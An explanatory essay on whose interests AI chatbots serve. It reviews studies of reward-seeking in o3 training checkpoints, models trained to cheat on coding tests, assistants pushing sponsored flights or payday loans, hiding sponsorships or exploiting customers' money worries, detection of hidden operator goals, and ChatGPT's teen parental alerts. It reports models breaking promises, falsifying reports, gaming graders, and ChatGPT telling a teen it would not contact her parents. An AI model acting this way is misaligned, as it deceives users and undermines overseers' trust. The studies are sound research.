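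*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. It reports that the average gap in the grader's favour over 14 coding tests grew from the early versions to the late ones, whether the other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The growth was clear on some tests and mixed on others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those three other authorities against each other.

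The largest effects came from a test of honesty. A supervisor asked the model to promise not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing at all costs and leaders who demanded honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise this often:

| | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Gap |
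|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking the promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The large change was in the other column, where the model became honest once the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

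The method also gave sensible results on two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On a simple set of Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, on which the training to cheat had a weaker effect, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

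Improving the grader may not be enough to protect users. A reward-seeking model serves them only while it expects a grader to reward it for doing so, and most conversations with the public have no grader. The released o3 had further training, however, so these figures do not describe the product people used. The tests were mostly short programming tasks, and the trend comes from one training run.

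The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find it. Olmo may not seek reward, or the method may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

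Developers usually try to remove an unwanted behavior by training on more varied tasks, so that the behavior no longer earns reward. But *Physics of RL*, an analysis of a toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, enough variety made reward-seeking dominant even when it started out very rare.

Training on many kinds of task may favor reward-seeking, a general habit of working out what the grader wants, over tricks that work on only one kind of task. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 rounds of training. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick specific to that task can be rewarded up to 1,000 times, as often as the general habit. If the developer spreads the rounds evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick can be rewarded at most ten times, while the general habit can still be rewarded in every round. This is a hypothesis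 from a toy model, and variety has other benefits, so it is more a reason to check for reward-seeking during training than to train on narrow tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make some traits more common during training. The framework should make arguments like this one easier to test.

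### Bringing the user back in

One remedy is to hire graders who are more like the users, because varied graders can correct mistakes that come from one group's limited experience. A farmer in Kenya, for example, may notice that advice about crop insurance assumes an American bank account, which a contractor in Texas would probably miss.

A representative mix of graders cannot correct a mistake that every group makes. If graders everywhere score an answer 0.6 points higher when it agrees with them, hiring ten times as many only gives the developer a more precise measure of the wrong preference. Where groups disagree, a reward model that has no information about who is asking gives each answer one score for all of them. If 60% of graders want short answers and 40% want long ones, training pushes the model towards short answers for everyone. Recruiting the right mix of graders therefore helps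 much less if the developer averages their scores. Each group's scores need to stay separate long enough for someone to see which groups are losing out.

Another option is to ask people for feedback after they know the consequences. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would heavily weight long-term satisfaction. Waiting months for every rating would be too slow, so Liang, Hu and colleagues, in *RLHS* (2025), showed evaluators a simulated outcome of following the model's advice before asking for a rating. In simulated consultations about shopping, restaurants and online courses, models trained this way served people's goals better than models trained on immediate ratings.

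Feedback collected later still comes from someone the model has influenced. A woman who has spent a year with a flattering chatbot may be very satisfied with it, partly because she has stopped asking anyone else. The people the advice hurt most may have left and never answer the survey, just as a test of preference predictors would miss patients who refused treatment and died. Feedback works best when it includes a fact that the user's mood cannot change, such as whether a user's food truck is still in business. Many requests to a chatbot, including those for advice about a marriage, have no such fact to check.

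Developers could also ask users directly what they want. A serious objection is that the GPT-4o update did something close to this and made things worse. But a thumbs-up only records whether someone liked an answer. A developer could instead ask a person in advance, when no flattering answer is on the screen, whether she wants the chatbot to tell her when it thinks she is wrong. Her reply would work a little like an advance directive, setting a rule for moments when her judgment may be less reliable. Asking in this way would also meet the pediatricians' condition that nobody should ask for a view without meaning to weigh it. A thumbs-down does not clearly meet that condition, because the person clicking cannot tell what effect it will have.

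OpenAI already lets people write standing instructions, and in 2025 it planned to offer several default personalities because one default could not suit everyone. These settings mainly affect the person who chooses them, so her choice can normally decide how the model treats her, which one vote among millions cannot do. However, most people never change their settings, and some would choose a personality that flatters them. A competent adult is entitled to a chatbot that cheers her on, but that choice is not consent to being misled about her budget, and it does not permit the model to feed her anger at somebody else. Developers still have to choose a default for everyone who never changes the settings, and they will continue to rely on graders to do so.

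## Companies that put a chatbot in front of their own customers

An airline that wants a chat assistant on its website usually rents a model from a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and writes the system prompt itself. The prompt specifies which company the model represents, how it should talk and what it should offer. The airline is the *operator*. It supervises the assistant and can rewrite the prompt at any time, while the customer sees only the chat.

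Suppose the airline cancels a woman's flight, and she asks the assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The refund is better for her, but the voucher saves the airline at least $270. The airline could use one sentence in the prompt to tell the assistant to promote the voucher.

Unlike the contractors who grade a model's answers, who have little stake in them, this operator gains when the customer chooses badly. In the notation of the kitchen example, the airline's estimate E is accurate, because it knows the customer would be better off with the refund. The airline uses the system prompt to set w, the weight on its own stake, and the assistant applies that weight in every conversation. Developers also train models to rank the system prompt above the customer's messages, which gives the airline an advantage over her from the start.

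### A hint to favour the sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged but did not require each assistant to favour a few sponsoring airlines. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in every trial so that no airline's reputation could affect the results. A customer asked for a flight, and the assistant could recommend a cheaper one or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Each model faced this choice 100 times for every combination of customer type and reasoning setting.

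Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to customers who seemed poor.

In a second test, the customer had already asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but replies that mentioned the alternative left out its price 21% of the time on average and the sponsorship 65% of the time. The ranges in the table cover different customers and reasoning settings.

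| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight (first test) | Hid the sponsorship when it brought up a sponsored flight (second test) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% |

Claude 4.5 Opus gave the most loyal advice of these four but almost never mentioned the sponsorship, so a customer would have had no way to tell its advice from advertising.

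Wu and colleagues also varied the customer's wealth and the airline's commission, then fitted a formula much like the one in the kitchen example:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (customer's gain) + γ × (company's gain)

The customer's gain is the price difference divided by her wealth, which is negative here because the sponsored flight costs more. The company's gain is its commission. At 10%, a $1,350 ticket earns the company $135 and costs the customer $750 more than a $600 one. The ratio γ/β corresponds to w, and α is the model's lean towards the sponsor independent of either gain. Most models leaned strongly towards the sponsor and responded to the customer's wealth, but less consistently to the commission. They seem to have followed the hint without calculating its value to the airline, although a model that nearly always recommends the sponsor has little room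 to respond to a higher commission.

Researchers can put a model through the same decision hundreds of times while changing the stakes, which nobody can do with a parent. This lets them estimate how much weight the model gives to different parties' interests, which outsiders cannot see in a person. But the method requires control of the prompt, which an outside auditor of a real airline's chatbot does not have.

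An operator that wants its chatbot to treat customers fairly may not succeed. When Wu and colleagues told the models to serve only the customer, most recommended the cheaper flight more often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The main findings held up, though GPT-4o favoured the sponsor less often than in the original study. The replication also showed how easily such measurements go wrong. In an early run, the model that judged the replies had access to the assistant's private reasoning. Because that reasoning contained the word "sponsoring", the judge marked the sponsorship as disclosed to the customer. The measured rate of hidden sponsorship was therefore 3%, compared with about 96% in the original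 study.

The most worrying test involved a customer in financial distress and a prompt that told the assistant to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 recommended one 71% of the time. The replication by Maier and colleagues counted any reply that named a lender or mentioned payday loans, which the two OpenAI models did in all 200 trials and the open models in 958 of 1,000. This count could include warnings, but a check of 30 replies suggested that they inflated the figure by less than two percentage points.

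### Using what the customer reveals

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, went on to ask whether assistants use a customer's troubles to sell to her. The voucher is one of their examples. They wrote 540 everyday decisions in 12 fields, including health, housing and travel, and tested 15 models in four steps:

1. They asked each model to choose between two options 20 times, with no sales goal. They kept the decision only if at least 12 answers were clear and at least 80% of those agreed.
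2. They made the other option the operator's goal, so that any rise in recommendations for it would come from the prompt.
3. They wrote customer messages in pairs that differed by one sentence. One customer said that money was extremely tight, for example, and the other that it was not an issue. Other pairs covered anxiety, lack of knowledge and having nobody to ask.
4. They varied the prompt. It could contain no goal, an openly stated goal, a goal that the assistant had to hide behind the manner of a neutral adviser, a goal described as company policy, or a goal with points for success.

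Two other models labelled the 619,600 replies, and two people checked a sample of 300. In the voucher case, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no goal. When it had a goal, it urged a customer who was short of money to take the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

The nine open models pushed the operator's option in 14% of replies when given no goal, 54% when given an open goal and 69% when offered points for success. The three Gemini models followed an open goal in 87–91% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any prompt.

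A model might push harder on everyone, so the researchers needed to separate that from aiming at people in trouble. Let V be the share of replies that use the customer's disclosure as a lever when she reveals a vulnerability, and C the same share when she says the opposite. With subscripts 1 for a goal and 0 for no goal,

targeting = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

If the share rises by 25 percentage points for customers short of money (from 5% to 30%) and by 15 for financially comfortable ones (from 3% to 18%), targeting is the difference, 10 points. The open models' actual targeting under an open goal was 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. Customers who said they did not understand the subject were slightly safer than those who said they did. The newest Gemini model's targeting was about 20 points for both money worries and distress.

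GPT-5.4 mini still pushed the goal in 31% of replies, but it was less likely to use money to pressure customers when they were short of it. It advised one such customer not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. So its developer seems to have limited this kind of exploitation without making the model useless for selling.

### Detecting a hidden goal from outside

A consumer-protection agency reading complaints would see the conversation but not the prompt. Jiang and colleagues divided the agency's job into three tasks: finding replies that use something a customer disclosed to push an option, telling those replies apart from ordinary sales talk, and working out whether an operator's goal caused the push.

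For each task, they trained small language models to classify replies, using labelled examples from the nine open models under an open goal. They tested these detectors on new scenarios, on other kinds of prompt and on replies from six commercial models not used in training. The test replies were split evenly between the two kinds, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The best detector distinguished exploitation from sales talk with 79% accuracy when given only the reply, and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose models with no special training reached at most 62%. The customer's message helps because a reassurance about cost that simply informs one person can exploit another.

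Detecting an operator's goal was about as successful at first, with 83% accuracy on the open models and 76–78% on the commercial ones. But detection became much less reliable when the prompt told the assistant to hide the goal. AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a true case above a false one (50% is no better than guessing), fell to 61% for the open models and 53% for the commercial ones. Two people who judged 50 of these replies got 56% and 66% right. Detectors still recognised the exploitation itself well, with an AUROC of about 90%.

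An auditor can therefore often show that an assistant exploited a customer, but not that the operator ordered it. That may be enough to protect customers, since an agency could make the airline fix its assistant whatever the cause. Diekema similarly judged parents' refusal of treatment by its likely outcome rather than their motive. Punishing the airline for manipulation is harder to justify, because the model may have pressured the customer without being instructed to.

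Training detectors on several kinds of prompt, including hidden goals, raised their AUROC for hidden goals on the commercial models from 53% to 84%. But detectors trained without one style of hiding did 14–20 points worse on that style than detectors trained with it, so an operator that invents a new style would probably regain some of its advantage.

Exploitative replies are also hard to police when they are rare. In one realistic mix, 9.1% of replies were exploitative. Suppose a detector screens 1,000 such replies and classifies 90% of both the exploitative and the harmless ones correctly. It would flag 82 of the 91 exploitative replies, but also 91 of the 909 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. A person would have to read every flagged conversation before anyone acted on it.

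The detectors also missed more cases among vulnerable customers. On the open models, they missed 15–29% of exploitative pushes when the customer had revealed a vulnerability, compared with 8–16% when she had said the opposite. This may be because replies that comfort an anxious customer use many of the same words as replies that exploit her. The tests covered only single replies in English to invented customers, and the operator's goal always went against the model's own advice. They did not measure how people acted on what the assistants said.

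Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals. An auditor could then check whether what a chatbot promoted matched its operator's goals, instead of guessing from the reply. An auditor could also pose as a customer and ask an airline's assistant the same question many times, sometimes mentioning that money is tight. One reply proves little, but a few hundred would show whether the advice favours the airline and whether it does so more when the customer is short of money.

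### What developers let operators do

The federal rules on child research limit what any parent may authorise, and AI companies publish similar limits for businesses that build on their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aimed for models that serve both users and these businesses, which it calls "developers", without seriously harming anyone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the document as a public framework that people can understand and help shape. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under this version, models should normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value, within boundaries that OpenAI sets.

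Faithfulness to intent is the foundation of the new version, but the airline and its passenger intend different things. The other four values favour the passenger: honesty and agency count against a hidden sales goal, and harm minimisation and care count against using her poverty to sell her a voucher. A model still has to weigh these values in each conversation, whereas a research board can look up which risks a parent may accept for a child.

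Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, explains how its Claude models should behave. Operators may restrict or adjust what Claude does, but they may not turn it against the users it is talking to. Whatever the operator says, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere. It should not deceive them in ways that damage their interests, or manipulate them by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions.

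Under this rule, the airline could tell Claude to discuss only its own flights, but could not tell it to use the woman's money worries to sell her the voucher. An undisclosed commission is harder to classify, because the assistant says nothing false. But keeping quiet looks much like deception if she would have chosen differently had she known. Claude 4.5 Opus, which Anthropic released before it published this constitution, nearly always kept quiet in Wu and colleagues' test.

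The developer enforces these limits itself, by training the model to refuse and through the terms that operators accept, but it also earns money from those operators. The Johns Hopkins review board was in a similar position, because it judged research by its own university. The board at least had to approve a study before it began, whereas an airline can change its chatbot's prompt in a minute without anyone's approval.

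Outside regulators can enforce advertising law. Wu and colleagues think that hiding a sponsorship could break the US ban on deceptive advertising, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires an online ad to show that it is an ad, who is behind it and why the user is seeing it. But regulators need evidence of a hidden goal, and that evidence is in the chatbot's prompt.

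### A duty of loyalty

Two philosophical papers from 2026 would hold these companies to a stricter standard. A *fiduciary*, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies this duty to companies whose assistants people come to rely on, because the companies control how the assistant behaves, users cannot check whether it serves them, and its attentive manner encourages users to trust it. Lange writes mainly about developers but assigns the duties to whoever has the relevant control, which would include an operator that sets a sales goal for the assistant.

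Lange derives four duties: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty forbids the company to put its own interests above the user's. A company with a conflict of interest must eliminate it if it can. Otherwise, it must neutralise the conflict so that it does not affect its judgment. If that fails, it must stop the activity. The airline could eliminate the conflict by dropping the voucher goal. It could try to neutralise it by putting a team with no sales targets in charge of the refund instructions, under independent review. If neither worked, the assistant would have to stop giving advice on refunds and just list the options.

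Much of this matches the pediatric approach. Both are based on the proxy's position rather than guesses about motives, and both call for a check by someone with no tie to the proxy. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) counts a child's guardian as a fiduciary and accepts that guardians make honest mistakes.

Lange sets a stricter standard than the pediatricians do. Medical ethicists treat a conflict of interest as a warning, so a mother may still give permission for one child to donate marrow to a sick sibling, as long as there are safeguards. Lange considers a conflict a breach of loyalty whether or not it causes harm. A trustee who puts a client's money into a venture she profits from has done wrong even if the venture succeeds.

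*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book to receive. A random fifth of the books were sponsored. When a chatbot was instructed to persuade readers to choose sponsored books, 61% chose one, compared with 22% of those who used an ordinary search page that ranked these books near the top. When offered a dollar in place of their book, the persuaded readers kept it about as often as the others did. After they learned about the sponsorship, about five percentage points fewer kept it.

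The readers had little measurable loss, probably because the sponsored books were, on average, as good as the rest. Nobody would therefore have grounds to intervene under a harm threshold, but the chatbot's owner would still be in breach of a duty of loyalty, however much the readers enjoyed their books.

The stricter rule seems right for an adviser that presents itself as neutral, because the customer has stopped protecting her own interests in return for its loyalty. It would be too strict for a shop that is open about selling. Lange doesn't object to profit, and applies the duties only where people have come to rely on an assistant over time. A budgeting assistant that a customer has consulted for a year would qualify, but a single chat about a refund probably would not. Erickson's test, whether a chatbot behaves like an adviser, would cover more of these brief chats. It would certainly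 cover Jiang and colleagues' hidden-goal case, in which the prompt required the assistant to sound neutral while selling.

Critics of earlier proposals to make digital platforms fiduciaries said that the companies' conflicts of interest were built into their business models, that nobody could enforce loyalty towards so many users, and that calling the companies fiduciaries might displace tougher regulation. Lange accepts that fiduciary duties should supplement regulation and competition policy. The enforcement problem remains, because a duty to millions of customers is hard to enforce if none of them can see the chatbot's prompt.

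### The operators' case

Operators can reply that businesses normally serve their own interests. Nobody expects an airline to sell a rival's tickets, and advertising can pay for a service that people would otherwise have to buy. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) rejects "single-minded loyalty" as the aim, partly because users' interests conflict and change, and asks whether companies that invest heavily in agents can expect some service in return.

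The e-book results partly support the operators, since persuasion did not leave readers with books they valued less. But a legitimate interest in selling does not require an assistant to use a customer's poverty as an argument, and GPT-5.4 mini was still able to sell without doing so.

Dissatisfied customers are sometimes free to leave, as operators can also point out. When OpenAI introduced ads to ChatGPT in February 2026, users could avoid them by paying or by accepting fewer free messages, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). But people can't leave over something they haven't noticed, and only 22% of the readers whom the chatbot was persuading sensed any bias. The woman with the cancelled flight also can't take her refund claim to another airline.

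Suspicious customers can protect themselves by first asking the chatbot for a neutral comparison table. Maier and colleagues found that this cut recommendations of the sponsored flight from 47% to 1% on the open models, and from 53% to zero on the two OpenAI models. This works for someone who is comparing flights and knows to ask. Maier and colleagues doubt that better-informed users or price-comparison sites would stop chatbots from promoting payday loans, and think that only the model's own safety training could.

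A customer might also send her own AI agent to shop. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026) varied which party a shopping agent acted for. Sellers can still influence an agent that works for the customer. In *CAVEAT* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol always made the best purchase in a test shop, but did so only 63% of the time once sponsored products appeared near the top of the results.

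Finally, operators argue that disclosure is enough. Erickson accepts disclosure as one remedy, along with removing the conflict or declining to answer. Sally Hubbard, in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, asks policymakers to make sure that agents either work for users or tell users that they work for a company. A customer who knows about the chatbot's goal can at least decide whether to carry on, but continuing to chat without knowing about it is not assent.

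In practice, disclosure is inconsistent. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, searched for ads in the online tools that AI agents use to look things up or shop. They found ads on only 0.57% of the 101,363 servers they could examine. Of 6,499 ads, just 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and whether the user sees that label depends on the agent's model. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment in which disclosing an ad lowered people's trust in the AI, which gives operators a reason not to disclose ads.

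Even clear disclosure had little effect in the e-book experiment. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored". In that group 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, only 27% of readers chose one, not significantly more than with the search page. Most of the effect came from the persuasion, so a rule that kept paid promotion out of the assistant's advice would protect customers better than a label. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an audit that found ChatGPT already shows its ads separately, below the answer.

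## Parents who receive alerts about a teenager's ChatGPT use

A teenager who uses ChatGPT may have a parent looking out for her, unlike a customer who uses an airline's chat assistant. But the parent sees almost nothing of the conversation and depends on OpenAI to report trouble. The teenager therefore has two proxies: OpenAI, which decides what the parent learns, and the parent, who decides how to respond.

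### From parental controls to ChatGPT for Teens

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, a proposal from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, includes his case among several. OpenAI's moderation software had flagged more than 300 of his messages for self-harm, but according to the family's lawsuit, his parents received no warning.

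That September OpenAI launched the controls described in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Parents who linked their account to a teenager's could block ChatGPT at certain hours, turn off features such as voice and image generation, and receive an alert if the teenager seemed to be thinking about self-harm. The controls applied only to teenagers whose accounts were linked to a parent's.

In January 2026 OpenAI said it would use software to estimate which users were under 18, based on signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they are active. It published *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) on 18 August, and now automatically gives a teen version to anyone who states an age from 13 to 17 or whom the software judges to be under 18. The teen version is the same model with extra filters, instructions and features, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment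 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. OpenAI also added alerts about eating disorders, which began working on 10 September. Alerts still depend on a parent, though the content filters no longer do.

### How an alert reaches a parent

Suppose Leila, who is 15, and her mother both use ChatGPT. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, an alert would work like this:

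1. Leila or her mother sends an invitation, and the other accepts it. It may then take a few hours before OpenAI can send alerts.
2. Some weeks later, Leila tells ChatGPT that she wants to die, and OpenAI's software flags the conversation.
3. A specially trained reviewer judges whether the concern is serious.
4. If it is, OpenAI notifies her mother by email, text message or a notification on her phone. The notice names the type of concern and may suggest sources of help, but it contains none of the conversation.
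5. Her mother decides what to do.

OpenAI also tells the parent if it deactivates a teenager's account over conversations about violence, though it may review those cases differently. Leila cannot change the settings her mother manages. Either of them can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI tells her mother if Leila does. When Leila turns 18, OpenAI informs them both and ends the link.

### Permission, assent and dissent in the link

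These features resemble the arrangements that pediatricians worked out, but each falls short somewhere.

| Feature | Nearest idea | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| The parent agrees to the link | Permission | OpenAI requires parental permission for users under 18 but does not check for it at signup |
| The teenager agrees to the link | Assent | She agrees once, perhaps as a condition of keeping her phone, and may not know what triggers an alert |
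| The teenager unlinks | Binding dissent | Her parent finds out, and she loses the alerts along with the restrictions |
| The link ends at 18 | An adult's right to consent | Her say does not grow between 13 and 17 |

OpenAI is right to require the teenager's acceptance, but assent also requires that someone tell her what to expect. During the tests, ChatGPT told the user of a 16-year-old's account that it would not contact her parents, although the account was linked to a parent and the alerts were on. This may be literally true, because OpenAI sends the alerts and the chatbot does not, but a frightened teenager would hardly notice the distinction. The assurance falls short of the honesty that pediatricians owe a child.

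Unlinking can give a teenager's refusal too much force or too little. Leila can stop all future alerts in the middle of a crisis, when a pediatrician might overrule her. But if she objects only to her mother's control over image generation, she still has to give up the suicide alerts to end it. OpenAI could let her reject the everyday restrictions and keep the alerts.

The testers found no meaningful difference between how ChatGPT treated a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. The older teenager should probably have more say over what her parents hear, just as older teenagers have more say in pediatric care.

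### What the testers found

The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after it. It rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

To test the alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's. Testers then played four teenagers in crisis, including a suicidal 14-year-old and a 16-year-old with an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no alert arrived even though all of them contained explicit disclosures.

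Alerts arrived for two accounts that testers had used for weeks, both supposedly belonging to 13-year-olds. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline number.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that called for a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | Three hours and three days | Within an hour |

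Two alerts for 450 prompts is less bad than it sounds, because almost half of the prompts did not warrant even a hotline number, and a mother who has just learned that her daughter may be suicidal does not need 200 more messages about it. One alert concerned suicide and self-harm and the other disordered eating, so each topic produced a warning. But neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI sent no more as the conversations continued, so a parent could not have known whether the danger had passed.

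The lack of alerts from the new accounts is more troubling, though OpenAI disputes what it means. The company said that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). A spokesperson explained that OpenAI first checks a parent's identity, to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong parent or to "a bad actor" (Tech Times UK, 2026, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*). The institute stood by its findings. It replied that some of the links were more than three hours old, which it said should have been long enough, but did not say how many.

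The institute concluded that alerts depend on weeks of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any one message is. That may be true, but the accounts with weeks of history also had weeks to finish linking, so the results would look much the same if OpenAI's explanation were correct. Testers could distinguish between the two explanations by linking a new account, waiting two days and then holding a single explicit conversation.

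Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, parents had reason to think the alerts were working as soon as the other person accepted the invitation, because the company added the waiting time to its help pages only after the tests. Alerts had also been slow in an earlier test by Common Sense Media in November 2025, when they took at least 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

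The institute also checked whether ChatGPT's own answers directed teenagers to help. Of its 390 mental health prompts, 201 called for a crisis resource.

| Share of the 201 answers that | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
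| Suggested talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT therefore missed more than one in four of the referrals that the psychiatrists wanted. The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six answers and could be chance. The fall in hotline referrals, from 63% to 3% on depression prompts, is less likely to be. ChatGPT also asked far fewer follow-up questions, such as whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Yet it gave a crisis resource in 27 of 30 answers about ADHD, none of which needed one.

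OpenAI told Fried that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline information reaching under-18s over the same period. Both sides could be correct, because the testers' prompts were not a sample of what teenagers write. Even in the tests, hotline referrals rose on some topics, such as substance use, where they went from 4% to 58%. The institute acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not have caused either change.

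Some teenagers register as adults and may never reach the teen version. Testers with accounts registered to 19-year-olds talked about middle school and said they were 13. After seven days and about 1,000 prompts, OpenAI had not moved any of the accounts to the teen version. The company says its age estimate can take two weeks, so the test was too short to show that the system fails, but it does show that a 13-year-old could spend at least a week without the full protections.

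The Youth AI Safety Institute also has a conflict of interest. It discloses on the official page for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that part of its funding comes from industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, and says it keeps complete editorial independence. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media's funders include OpenAI. That money would tempt an assessor to be lenient, so it hardly explains such a harsh verdict. But an advocacy group also gains attention from alarming results, which is a reason to look closely at how it ran the tests.

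### Missed crises and false alarms

A system that catches more crises will usually also send more families false alarms. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it would rather alert a parent by mistake than stay silent. It has published no figures that would let outsiders check how well the alerts work, so the rates in this example are assumptions.

Suppose 100,000 teenagers have a link to a parent, and in one month 200 of them tell ChatGPT about a real crisis. OpenAI could choose between two settings:

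| | Cautious setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alert for a teenager in crisis (assumed) | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of an alert for any other teenager (assumed) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Crises caught | 120 | 180 |
| Crises missed | 80 | 20 |
| False alarms | About 100 | About 1,000 |

The sensitive setting catches 60 more crises and causes about 900 more false alarms, or 15 for each extra crisis. This setting is worth choosing if missing a crisis is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Most parents would probably accept 15 false alarms to catch one more suicide crisis. But about 85% of the alerts would be false, and a parent who has received two false alerts may not take the third seriously.

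The calculation also assumes that the extra alerts don't change how teenagers use ChatGPT. If the alerts led a third of those in crisis to unlink their accounts or say nothing, only 133 would remain for the system to detect. The sensitive setting would catch 90% of them, or 120, which is no better than the cautious setting. It would still send nearly 1,000 false alarms.

Human reviewers improve the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, because the software can flag more conversations if a person then discards most of the mistakes. But reviewing takes time and lets a stranger read what the teenager wrote. Josh Golin, a child-safety advocate quoted by Engadget, doubted that OpenAI had hired enough people to review chats thoroughly. He wanted to know how many chats the company reviews each day and how long it spends on each.

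The America First Policy Institute would require companies to publish how often their safeguards miss real cases. This would be valuable, but missed cases are harder to count than alerts because nobody has a list of them. OpenAI could estimate the number by having clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations with identifying details removed.

### How much parents should see

The same think tank wants laws to go well beyond alerts. A minor's account would be a *custodial account*, linked to a parent by default, with no way for the child to avoid it. Parents would choose how closely to monitor the account, from weekly summaries to immediate alerts, and would set limits on what the chatbot could discuss. They would also be notified when certain words came up, such as "anxiety", "sex" or "murder".

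The strongest argument for this plan is that optional controls protect only the families who use them. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* similarly argues that parental controls fail most families because people do not understand or adopt them. But the plan requires only a parent's permission and gives the teenager no say. Keyword alerts are also crude. A boy writing an essay on *Macbeth* would set off the alert for "murder", while a girl who wrote that everyone would be better off without her might not set off any.

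Many parents want to see more than OpenAI shows them. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 invented chatbot exchanges, such as one in which a child asks whether to climb onto the roof to see the stars. Twenty parents wanted alerts about worrying activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries. Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often. Few parents mentioned the child's privacy, and some said that safety should come first.

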